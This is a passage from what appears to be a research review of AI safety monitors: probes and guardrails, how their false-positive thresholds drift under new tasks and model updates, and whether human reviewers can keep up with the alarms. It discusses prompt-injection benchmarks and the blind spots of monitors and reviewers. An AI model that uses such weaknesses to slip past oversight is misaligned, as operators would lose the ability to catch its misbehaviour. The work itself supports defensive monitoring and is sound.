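The third setting used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the material that an agent's tools return. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms flagged 14 of 75 benign cases (18.7%) when the monitor used activations alone, and 15 of 75 (20.0%) when it used text or both. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, we would expect about four false alarms, and Gao puts the chance of 14 or more at 0.17%. The excess may be due to the test using different user tasks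 from the calibration set.

The activation monitor's 5% threshold flagged none of the 75 test cases. That threshold was the second-highest of the 100 calibration scores, and the 10% threshold was the fifth-highest. Fourteen test cases therefore scored between the two thresholds, compared with only two calibration cases. An operator who had tried only the 5% threshold would not have noticed the mismatch.

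Another AgentDojo probe, which averaged activations over the whole input, had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% target and only 4 at the 10% target. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks single attempts, but the threshold depends on the highest score among a case's ten attempts, so a few high-scoring safe attempts can push the threshold above nearly all other scores.

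The AgentDojo results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, one kind of attack and four groups of tasks. They include only 38 positive cases, when Gao had set a minimum of 40 beforehand. Few real systems retry a task ten times. The audit shows that a certified threshold can fail on new tasks, but not how often it does.

Text-based guardrails can fail in the same way. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes one that flags replies by their similarity to other text. For each of two models, its threshold flagged none of 192 legitimate replies during calibration. With new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 (7.8%) for one model and 69 of 192 (35.9%) for the other. If the replies had been independent and from the same source, zero alarms in 192 would have ruled out a false-positive rate above about 1.6% with 95% confidence. For one model, the stricter threshold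 also cut detections from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

### Probes compared with the model's own refusals

A model that refuses a harmful request has in effect already flagged it, without a separate monitor. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested whether probes catch more than refusals do. They used 15 open models and 2,248 requests, reworded so that harmful ones looked innocent and harmless ones looked alarming. The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless requests and 32% of the harmful ones. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold to flag as many harmless requests as the model had refused, so that the detection rates could be compared.

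| Monitor | Harmful requests caught (median) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the user's request | 23% |
| Linear probe at the same place | 32% |
| Text classifier trained on the same examples as the linear probe | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

Latent Guard is a published monitor that compares an activation with the average activations of harmful and harmless examples. Every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new prompts from the same sources as the larger training sets. On the reworded requests, Latent Guard's AUROC was 0.62 when measured at the end of the request, so its near-perfect test results did little to predict how it would handle different wording.

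The apparent success of reading internals, at 44%, may partly reflect the model's plan to answer or refuse, which the activation also contains just before the reply. To separate this plan from information about the request, Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models and looked only at requests that one refused and the other answered. For each model, they calculated the probability that its monitor scored a request the model refused above one the model answered. They then added the two probabilities and subtracted 1. If the scores depended only on the request, both monitors would rank the requests alike. Because each request refused by one model was answered by the other, the two probabilities would then sum to 1, as 0.7 and 0.3 do, and the result would be 0.

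The result was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply, the latter about half the value for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal. All 38 probes and similar monitors that clearly beat the refusals also followed the model's decision. Some of their extra detections weren't real gains, because the researchers identified refusals by looking for stock phrases. In a sample of 135 harmful requests that this method counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded differently.

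This weakens the case for probes as an independent check on misuse. A probe that follows the model's decision will tend to miss the requests an operator most needs to catch, which are those the model is fully willing to answer. The probes that didn't follow the decision did about as well as text classifiers trained on the same examples, so their main advantage is that they take less compute. This fits Gao's argument that activations contain no information that isn't already in the text.

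The result may not extend to a model's own misbehaviour, because a monitor for deception or sabotage is supposed to read what the model is about to do. The study also covers only simple probes at single token positions, not the rolling windows or attention weighting that Google DeepMind tested. Anthropic found that a probe and a text classifier together stopped more attacks than two text classifiers, so adding a probe can help even if the probe alone is no better than a text classifier.

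The probe's performance depended heavily on which harmless requests were used to set its threshold. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds using only harmless requests with alarming words, such as a request for synonyms for "murder" to use in an essay, the linear probe's detection rate for harmful requests was 47 percentage points higher than that of the models' refusals. The probe's training data had included similar harmless examples. But at the same threshold, it flagged 59% of harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak-style language, while the models refused 4% of them. An operator who set the threshold on the first kind of request and then received the second would exceed the false-positive budget many times over.

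### What a model update does to a frozen probe

The model can change even if the traffic doesn't. Developers fine-tune models by training them further and quantize them by storing their weights with fewer bits to save memory, and both change the activations that a probe depends on. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for four properties and tested them after twelve kinds of update to two open models. Across 2,520 tests, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in only 1–3% after quantization. It fell below 0.70 in about 14% of cases after fine-tuning and in none after quantization alone.

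The medians in this table cover every kind of update, including the mostly harmless quantization.

| What the probe detects | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection at a 1% false-positive rate | Tests with a large AUROC drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High-stakes requests | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Personal information | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
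| Requests the model should refuse | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

The probe for high-stakes requests lost little AUROC, but its detection rate at a strict threshold fell the most. These losses are rough estimates because each test set had at most about 150 benign prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate allows only one or two false positives.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how many false alarms old thresholds give after a model is updated, which Duan didn't do. They trained linear probes for harmful prompts, set thresholds to flag 1% of benign ones, and then swapped each model for a later public version. In one group of nine tests, most of the updates turned a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of those tests. In a second group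 of nine, mostly on models that already followed instructions, it at least doubled in two tests and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also differed in how the prompts were formatted, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

In the worst case, an update to Mistral 7B raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by only 0.0058. Harmless prompts that sound dangerous were affected most. At one middle layer, the probe flagged 5% of them before the update and 48% after it.

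If an update adds the same amount to every score, AUROC stays the same but more benign scores cross the threshold. With Gaussian scores, the effect is larger for stricter thresholds:

| Intended false-positive rate | Rate after scores rise by 0.5 standard deviations | Rate after they rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 26% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.05% | 0.26% | 1.1% |

On the hypothetical service, a rise of half a standard deviation would increase false alarms from 5,000 a day to about 26,000. Shire and Kim's results follow the same pattern. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests with thresholds set for 1%, but in only 5 with thresholds set for 5%. Real updates also change the spread of the scores. In 120 cases, the rate had clearly moved. The change in the average alone predicted the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 27% of these cases, while the average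 and standard deviation together did so in 86%.

Training meant to make a model safer can push a safety probe's false-positive rate especially far above its target. After 25 training steps on safety data, the rate for Mistral 7B was 21 times its target at the worst-affected layer. The same amount of general instruction training raised it to only 1.6 times the target.

Later training stages may matter less. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probes trained at several stages of the OLMo models to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Probes from the stages after basic training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with one another, where 1 means that two probes point in the same direction. Their similarity to the base model's probe was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one.

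### Repairing a probe or moving it to another model

An update usually moves the information a probe needs without destroying it. In 42 of Duan's tests, retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Another repair, called realignment, needs no labels. The developer runs the same texts through the old and new models, finds a matrix that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones, and feeds these to the old probe. Realignment repaired all 111 cases that needed it. But a repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70, and neither criterion measures false alarms.

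Shire and Kim also found that one way of fitting the matrix left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, and another did so in 13. So even when realignment restores a probe's ranking, the operator still has to set a new threshold.

Another approach is to describe activations in a way that changes less between models. Bakker and Louizos (2026) do this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They chose a few hundred texts as anchors and ran them through every model. For each text, they joined the activations from all layers into one long list. They then replaced each example's list with its angles to the anchors' lists. With 300 anchors, every example becomes 300 angles, whatever the size of the model, so a probe trained on these angles in one model can run unchanged on another.

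On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC margin over guessing, which scores 0.5. For unsafe replies in one dataset, AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864, so the probes kept 81% of that margin. In another dataset they kept 90%. The probes also held up better than standard ones when Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned or quantized the models.

Probes sometimes failed outright when transferred to another model. One that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem had an AUROC of only 0.52 on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. A probe trained directly on GPT-OSS reached about 0.79, so the model's internal state did contain the relevant information. Transfer losses were also larger when the researchers measured detection at a 10% false-positive rate, which is still 200 times the hypothetical service's budget. Reusing a probe could save developers much of the labelling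 for a new model, but they would still need to calibrate it.

### A recalibration routine and its costs

Recalibration after an update could work as follows:

1. Keep a set of benign episodes and a smaller set of known bad ones, and use neither for training.
2. When the model, its standing instructions or its text format changes, run both sets through the new version before release.
3. Count how many benign episodes exceed the old threshold, to learn how far the false-positive rate has moved.
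4. Set a new threshold from the new benign scores.
5. Measure detection on the bad episodes. If it is too low, retrain or realign the probe, then set the threshold again with benign episodes that played no part in the repair.

In the nine tests where updates had mostly raised false alarms, Shire and Kim set new thresholds from 1,000 stored benign prompts. Averaged over many random splits of the data, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. But a single threshold set at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores would typically give a rate from about 0.7% to 1.3%.

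A new threshold doesn't restore lost detection. After the worst Mistral update, the old threshold caught 79% of harmful prompts, but only because it flagged a large share of all inputs. The new threshold caught 35%, down from 40% before the update. Step 5 is therefore necessary, although there are too few known cases of misalignment that arises late to test it properly.

The calculation takes little compute. On the hypothetical service, 60,000 benign episodes contain 1.2 billion tokens, or 0.6% of one day's traffic. With that many episodes, the threshold is the 21st-highest benign score, so reviewers need to check little more than the top 21 episodes, which takes about three and a half hours at ten minutes each. The operator should also protect the stored set from tampering, because adding a few high-scoring bad episodes would raise the threshold.

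Old episodes may not be enough to reset the threshold for an agent. Shire and Kim tested prompts, which stay the same when the model changes. An agent's episode consists largely of text that the model wrote, and the new version would have written something else. Running the old text through the new version shows how the activations have changed, but not how the monitor would score text that the new version writes itself. The operator would also need fresh runs from the new version, and could perhaps collect them by releasing it to a small share of users while the monitor's alarms have no effect.

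Frequent updates also weaken the guarantee. Gao notes that a certificate for one threshold doesn't cover a series of redeployments. If twelve monthly thresholds are each certified with 95% confidence on independent calibration sets, there is up to a 46% chance that at least one exceeds its false-positive limit. Dividing the 5% risk equally among the twelve thresholds keeps that chance to at most 5%, but raises the minimum size of each calibration set for a 0.05% target from 5,990 episodes to about 11,000.

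An operator with many probes can decide which to check first. Duan trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before anyone tested the updated model. Checking the 30% of cases with the highest predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the large AUROC drops than simpler ways of choosing. For checking thresholds, Shire and Kim estimated the new false-positive rate from the average μ and standard deviation σ of the stored benign prompts' new scores:

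estimated rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

where T is the old threshold and Φ gives the share of a standard Gaussian distribution below a value. Raising an alert when this estimate had at least doubled or halved caught 92% of the damaged cases and cleared 90% of the rest. A rule that looked for drops in AUROC caught 2%.

### What a change in the alarm rate can't show

It would be easier still to watch the alarm rate on live traffic, which needs no stored episodes or labels. But that rate mixes true and false alarms:

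alarm rate = πd + (1 − π)f

The operator observes only the left side of the equation and doesn't know the base rate π, the detection rate d or the false-positive rate f. Suppose alarms on the hypothetical service double from about 5,000 to 10,000 a day. Any of three changes could produce the same count. An update may have raised benign scores until the false-positive rate reached 0.10%. A new group of customers may be asking legitimate questions about computer security. Or bad episodes may have risen from 10 a day to about 6,300, with the monitor still catching 80% of them.

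An operator who raises the threshold until alarms return to their old level may be hiding a rise in harmful prompts. Shire and Kim tested a similar fix, setting the new threshold to flag the same share of unlabelled traffic as before the update. It worked well when harmful prompts made up 1% of traffic both before and after the update. When their share rose to 5%, the new threshold was too high. False alarms fell to between 12% and 31% of their target, and the probes caught only 21–23% of harmful prompts on one dataset and about 32% on the other.

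A drop in the alarm rate can also mislead operators. In the only test where the false-positive rate fell by more than half, an update to a different Mistral model cut it to about a twentieth, but also cut the detection rate from 74% to 37%. If attacks were rare, the operator would notice only the large drop in false alarms and might mistake the update for an improvement.

Running the stored benign episodes through the current model helps separate these causes. If their scores haven't changed but live alarms have doubled, the cause is probably in the traffic. Misalignment that spread through shared memory files would produce the same pattern, because the model's weights wouldn't have changed. If the model keeps learning during deployment, the scores on the stored episodes may change too, and the operator couldn't rule out that the model's behaviour had also changed.

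Only labelling alarms as true or false can then show whether misbehaviour or a change in harmless use caused the doubling, but a few labels may be enough. If misbehaviour caused it, about half of all alarms would now be true, and the chance that ten randomly chosen alarms were all false would be about 0.1%. If harmless use caused it, all ten would almost certainly be false. Reviewing ten alarms at ten minutes each takes less than two hours, but the check works only if the reviewers can recognise the misbehaviour.

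## Can human reviewers keep up with the alarms?

The hypothetical service raises about 5,000 alarms a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes about 833 hours a day, or 104 eight-hour shifts. If each reviewer works five days in seven, the operator needs about 146 reviewers, before allowing for holidays or sickness.

The assumed ten-minute check is optimistic for long episodes. An episode of 20,000 tokens is roughly 15,000 English words, which take an hour to read at 250 words a minute. One of 200,000 tokens would take ten hours. A ten-minute check is realistic only if the monitor shows the reviewer where to look. A monitor that uses the highest score can point to the token that set it off, and a CUSUM can point to the last step at which its sum was zero. In the earlier CUSUM example, that was step 7, just before the bad behaviour began. But some misbehaviour, such as the final report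 about the fake return label, looks innocent without the earlier steps.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of their monitors give neither review times nor the share of alarms that proved true.

### From staff numbers to a false-positive rate

If A alarms arrive each day and reviewers can check only C of them, the backlog grows by A − C a day. With 100 reviewers on shift, C is 4,800, so if A is 5,000, the backlog grows by 200 a day and reaches 73,000 after a year. Reviewers who take alarms in order would then reach a new one about 15 days after it arrives, long after an agent copying customer data would have finished.

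Review capacity also has to exceed the average alarm rate, because alarms come in bursts. A burst of B extra alarms takes B / (C − A) days to clear, where C − A is the spare daily review capacity. If one customer's automated job sets off 2,000 false alarms overnight, 105 reviewers, who can handle 40 extra alarms a day, would need 50 days to clear the backlog. With 115 reviewers, it would take about four. No reasonable amount of spare capacity would cover a bad model update. If an update raised alarms to 26,000 a day, 115 reviewers would fall behind by about 143,000 alarms in a week. After the operator fixed the threshold, they would need nine months to catch up.

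The operator can therefore work backwards from the staff available:

highest affordable false-positive rate = u × 480 × R / (m × N)

Here R is the number of reviewers on shift each day, 480 is the minutes in a shift, m is the minutes per alarm and N is the number of episodes per day. The factor u is the share of reviewers' time that an average day should fill. These are the rates for 10 million episodes a day with u at 90%:

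| Reviewers on shift | 2 minutes per alarm | 10 minutes per alarm | 60 minutes per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.022% | 0.0043% | 0.0007% |
| 50 | 0.11% | 0.022% | 0.0036% |
| 115 | 0.25% | 0.050% | 0.0083% |

The time per alarm matters as much as the number of reviewers. Fifty reviewers who settle an alarm in two minutes can handle more alarms than 115 reviewers who need ten minutes.

### Slower responses and ignored alarms

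The formula doesn't account for reviewers paying less attention as false alarms accumulate, a problem hospitals have long had. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) define alarm fatigue as the desensitisation of clinicians by numerous alarms, many of them false or clinically irrelevant. They recorded every monitor alarm from 461 intensive-care patients for 31 days and counted more than 2.5 million, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and found 88.8% of them false. The paper also describes a patient who died in a leading hospital after repeated low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing.

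Alarm fatigue can slow responses. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. They compared how long a nurse took to respond to a potentially critical alarm when no clinician was in the room with how many alarms needing no action the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

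| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The modelled times make the ward's pattern look smoother than it was. The observed median response time on the ward was lowest for the patients with the most alarms, at 8.3 minutes. But nurses took more than 57 minutes to respond to a quarter of that group's alarms, compared with more than 18 minutes for a quarter of the alarms in the group with the fewest. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were, so busy nurses may explain part of the result.

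Other alarms get no response at all. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) reports a study in which nurses on a general children's unit did not respond to 67% of alarms. Often they had judged, perhaps correctly, that the patient needed nothing further. The danger is that nurses will keep ignoring alarms when this is no longer true. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described silencing an alarm without checking it when it had been sounding for days. Another recalled a colleague who missed a sudden fall in a patient's blood pressure because somebody had silenced the alarm for it.

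More accurate monitors would not have solved the hospital's problem, because most of the correct alarms needed no action. On the ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, 38.9% of alarms about a patient's condition correctly described it, but only 1.0% called for any action. In intensive care the figures were 75.6% and 12.9%. An AI service could have the same problem. Raghav's probe flagged permitted disclosures as well as forbidden ones, and an alarm about a permitted disclosure takes a reviewer as much time as one caused by a chance fluctuation. For staffing purposes, the false-positive budget should include every alarm that needs no action.

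Laboratory experiments give better evidence that unreliability itself causes the neglect. Bonafide and colleagues cite two from 1995 as showing that people exposed to many false alarms quickly learn to respond slowly or not at all. One of the two studies described this as probability matching, or responding to roughly the share of alarms that are true. On the hypothetical service, where one alarm in 626 is true, reviewers who checked that share at random would check eight alarms a day and catch a bad episode about once every 11 weeks. Paid reviewers can't openly ignore the other 99.8% of alarms, but they can skim them.

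Security operations centres, where analysts watch for attacks on an organisation's computers, resemble alarm review more closely than a ward does, because the analysts' main task is to read alerts and the evidence is mostly text. Erbacher cites a survey of security executives at large companies, 37% of whom said they received more than 10,000 alerts a month. Of those alerts, 52% were false and 64% were redundant. These are executives' estimates, and they don't show how carefully analysts read the alerts. Erbacher also objects that nobody has validated a common defence of noisy detectors, that analysts can dismiss most false positives at a glance.

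### Missing what is rare

A reviewer who opens every alarm promptly can still misjudge it. In visual search, people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that established it. In that experiment, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

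If reviewers on the hypothetical service missed 30% of true alarms, they would confirm 5.6 of the 8 that reach them each day. The whole system would then catch 56% of bad episodes instead of 80%, with the same monitor.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. The analysis found no reliable loss in people's ability to tell targets from non-targets, and no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists.

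Some of this caution is sensible. A reviewer who wrongly confirmed 1% of false alarms would escalate 50 innocent episodes a day, nine for every real one. But the reviewer's job is to find the real ones, and someone who is nearly always right to answer "false alarm" gets little practice at giving any other answer.

The shift away from reporting rare targets was larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. A supervisor who marked each verdict right or wrong on a queue of mostly false alarms might therefore make reviewers more reluctant to report misbehaviour. Without feedback, the bias can reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which people who saw fewer examples of a category began to count more doubtful cases as belonging to it. A reviewer deciding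 whether an agent "exceeded its instructions" might similarly start to report milder and milder conduct.

It isn't clear which of these tasks transcript review resembles. Looking for one forbidden command in a long log is a search, while judging whether a report was misleading is closer to classification. The experiments used images, mostly with targets in 2–5% of them, and few tested rates below 1%, whereas true alarms make up only 0.16% of the hypothetical queue. Transcript reviewers will probably also lose trust in unreliable alarms and hesitate to report rare targets in some form, since each effect appears in several quite different settings. The size of these effects in transcript review is untested, as is the effect of reading for an hour before each decision.

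Hospital delays may be a better guide to how users respond to alarms than to how professional reviewers do. OpenAI's long-horizon monitor sends its alarms to the user, who is busy with something else and wants the work finished. This spreads the reviewing across many people. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, someone who starts ten episodes a day would see about two false alarms a year, too few to cause much fatigue unless they clustered on that person's kind of work. But the user may not understand what the agent did, and if the monitor is meant to detect misuse, the user may be the one misusing the agent.

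### What reviewers make of the monitor's score

Reviewers can also trust an alarm too much. Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is when judging its probability from the evidence at hand. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) notes that even physicians mistake the share of cancers that a screening test detects for the share of positive results that are correct.

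The researchers then tested how neglect of base rates combines with bias in an AI. They asked 46 people online to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, first alone and then with an AI's advice. One version of the AI was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. The biased version made people worse at judging when to rely on the advice, and its bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The participants were lay people receiving diagnoses from an AI, whereas a monitor's reviewers would be trained staff receiving alerts about one.

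The result still suggests caution, because developers usually train probes on data in which bad examples are far more common than in use. Suppose half the training episodes were bad and the probe gives an episode a score of 0.9. If that score is accurate for the training mix, the odds that the episode is bad are 9 to 1. On a service where one episode in a million is bad, the same evidence implies a probability of about 9 in a million. A reviewer who sees "0.9" is unlikely to think of that number. The operator could instead show what fraction of past alarms with similar scores were correct, though a reviewer who sees "1 in 600" every time may stop checking carefully.

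### Remedies and the errors they leave

Automated triage, the second stage of a cascade, reduces reviewers' work the most. The classifier in the earlier example, which confirmed 90% of true alarms, would leave about 57 alarms a day, or less than ten hours of checking. Reviewing would also be easier, because a much larger share of those alarms would be real. Two people could independently read every alarm in a total of 19 hours a day, but experiments disagree on whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect. The classifier would also discard about 0.8 true alarms a day, along with nearly 5,000 false ones. Reviewers who sampled 100 discards a day would find a true alarm roughly every two months.

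Grouping alarms helps when many have the same cause. Raghav's probe raised 77 flags in 30 episodes, so reviewing by episode would cut the number of checks by more than half. An operator can also group similar episodes. Reviewers might check 20 of the 2,000 alarms that the customer's job set off overnight and close the rest, which would take a little over three hours instead of 333. But if one of the 2,000 was a real problem, a random sample of 20 would have only a 1% chance of including it. It is safer to group episodes by the content of their flagged passages than by customer, and to read separately any episode in which the agent took an unusual action.

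When reviewers can't read everything, they should start where a minute of their time prevents the most harm:

priority = probability that the alarm is true × harm prevented / minutes to check

If an alarm has a 0.1% chance of being true, has $1 million at stake and takes 20 minutes to check, checking it is worth an expected $50 a minute. An alarm with a 2% chance of being true, $10,000 at stake and a 5-minute check is worth $40 a minute, so it ranks lower despite being 20 times as likely to be true. The ranking's accuracy depends on its estimates of harm, which will be poorest for misbehaviour that nobody expected. If there is a permanent backlog, reviewers never read the alarms at the bottom.

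Ranking doesn't remove the reluctance to report rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* in which people picked the item most like the target instead of saying whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect vanished, but it returned when later researchers added a second step in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target.

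Becker and colleagues tested planted cases, which they call probe trials (these are unrelated to probe classifiers). Airports already use this method, with software that inserts a fictitious weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained one. Adding 50 displays with a T, and showing people the answer afterwards, improved detection in the other 250 without raising false alarms. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in earlier work, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms.

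The second experiment exposed a more serious limit. People looked for either of two letters, and when all the planted cases contained one of them, detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. Planted cases drew people's eyes first to items that resembled the planted target, but didn't make people inspect more items. Reviewers who practised on planted cases of stolen passwords might get better at spotting those but not at spotting falsified reports. Developers have few real examples of late-arising misalignment to plant.

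Planting about 255 cases a day in the hypothetical queue would raise the share of real or realistic misbehaviour from 0.16% to 5% and take only about five extra shifts. The operator would also learn how often reviewers miss the kinds of misbehaviour it plants, provided that they can't recognise the tests. This may not be the best use of reviewers' time, though. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

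All these remedies concern episodes that the monitor flagged. To learn what it misses, reviewers also have to read some unflagged episodes. If the monitor missed two bad episodes a day among 10 million, randomly auditing 500 a day would take 83 hours of work each day and find a missed one about every 27 years. Auditing just below the threshold is more productive. If half the missed episodes were among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged ones, 500 checks a day there would find one about every 20 days. These checks would still miss misbehaviour with low scores, and a monitor could easily give low scores to behaviour that first appeared after it was trained. Random audits are useful against such misbehaviour only when it is common. If misalignment spread to one episode in 1,000 without raising the scores, 500 random checks a day would have a 97% chance of including a case within a week.
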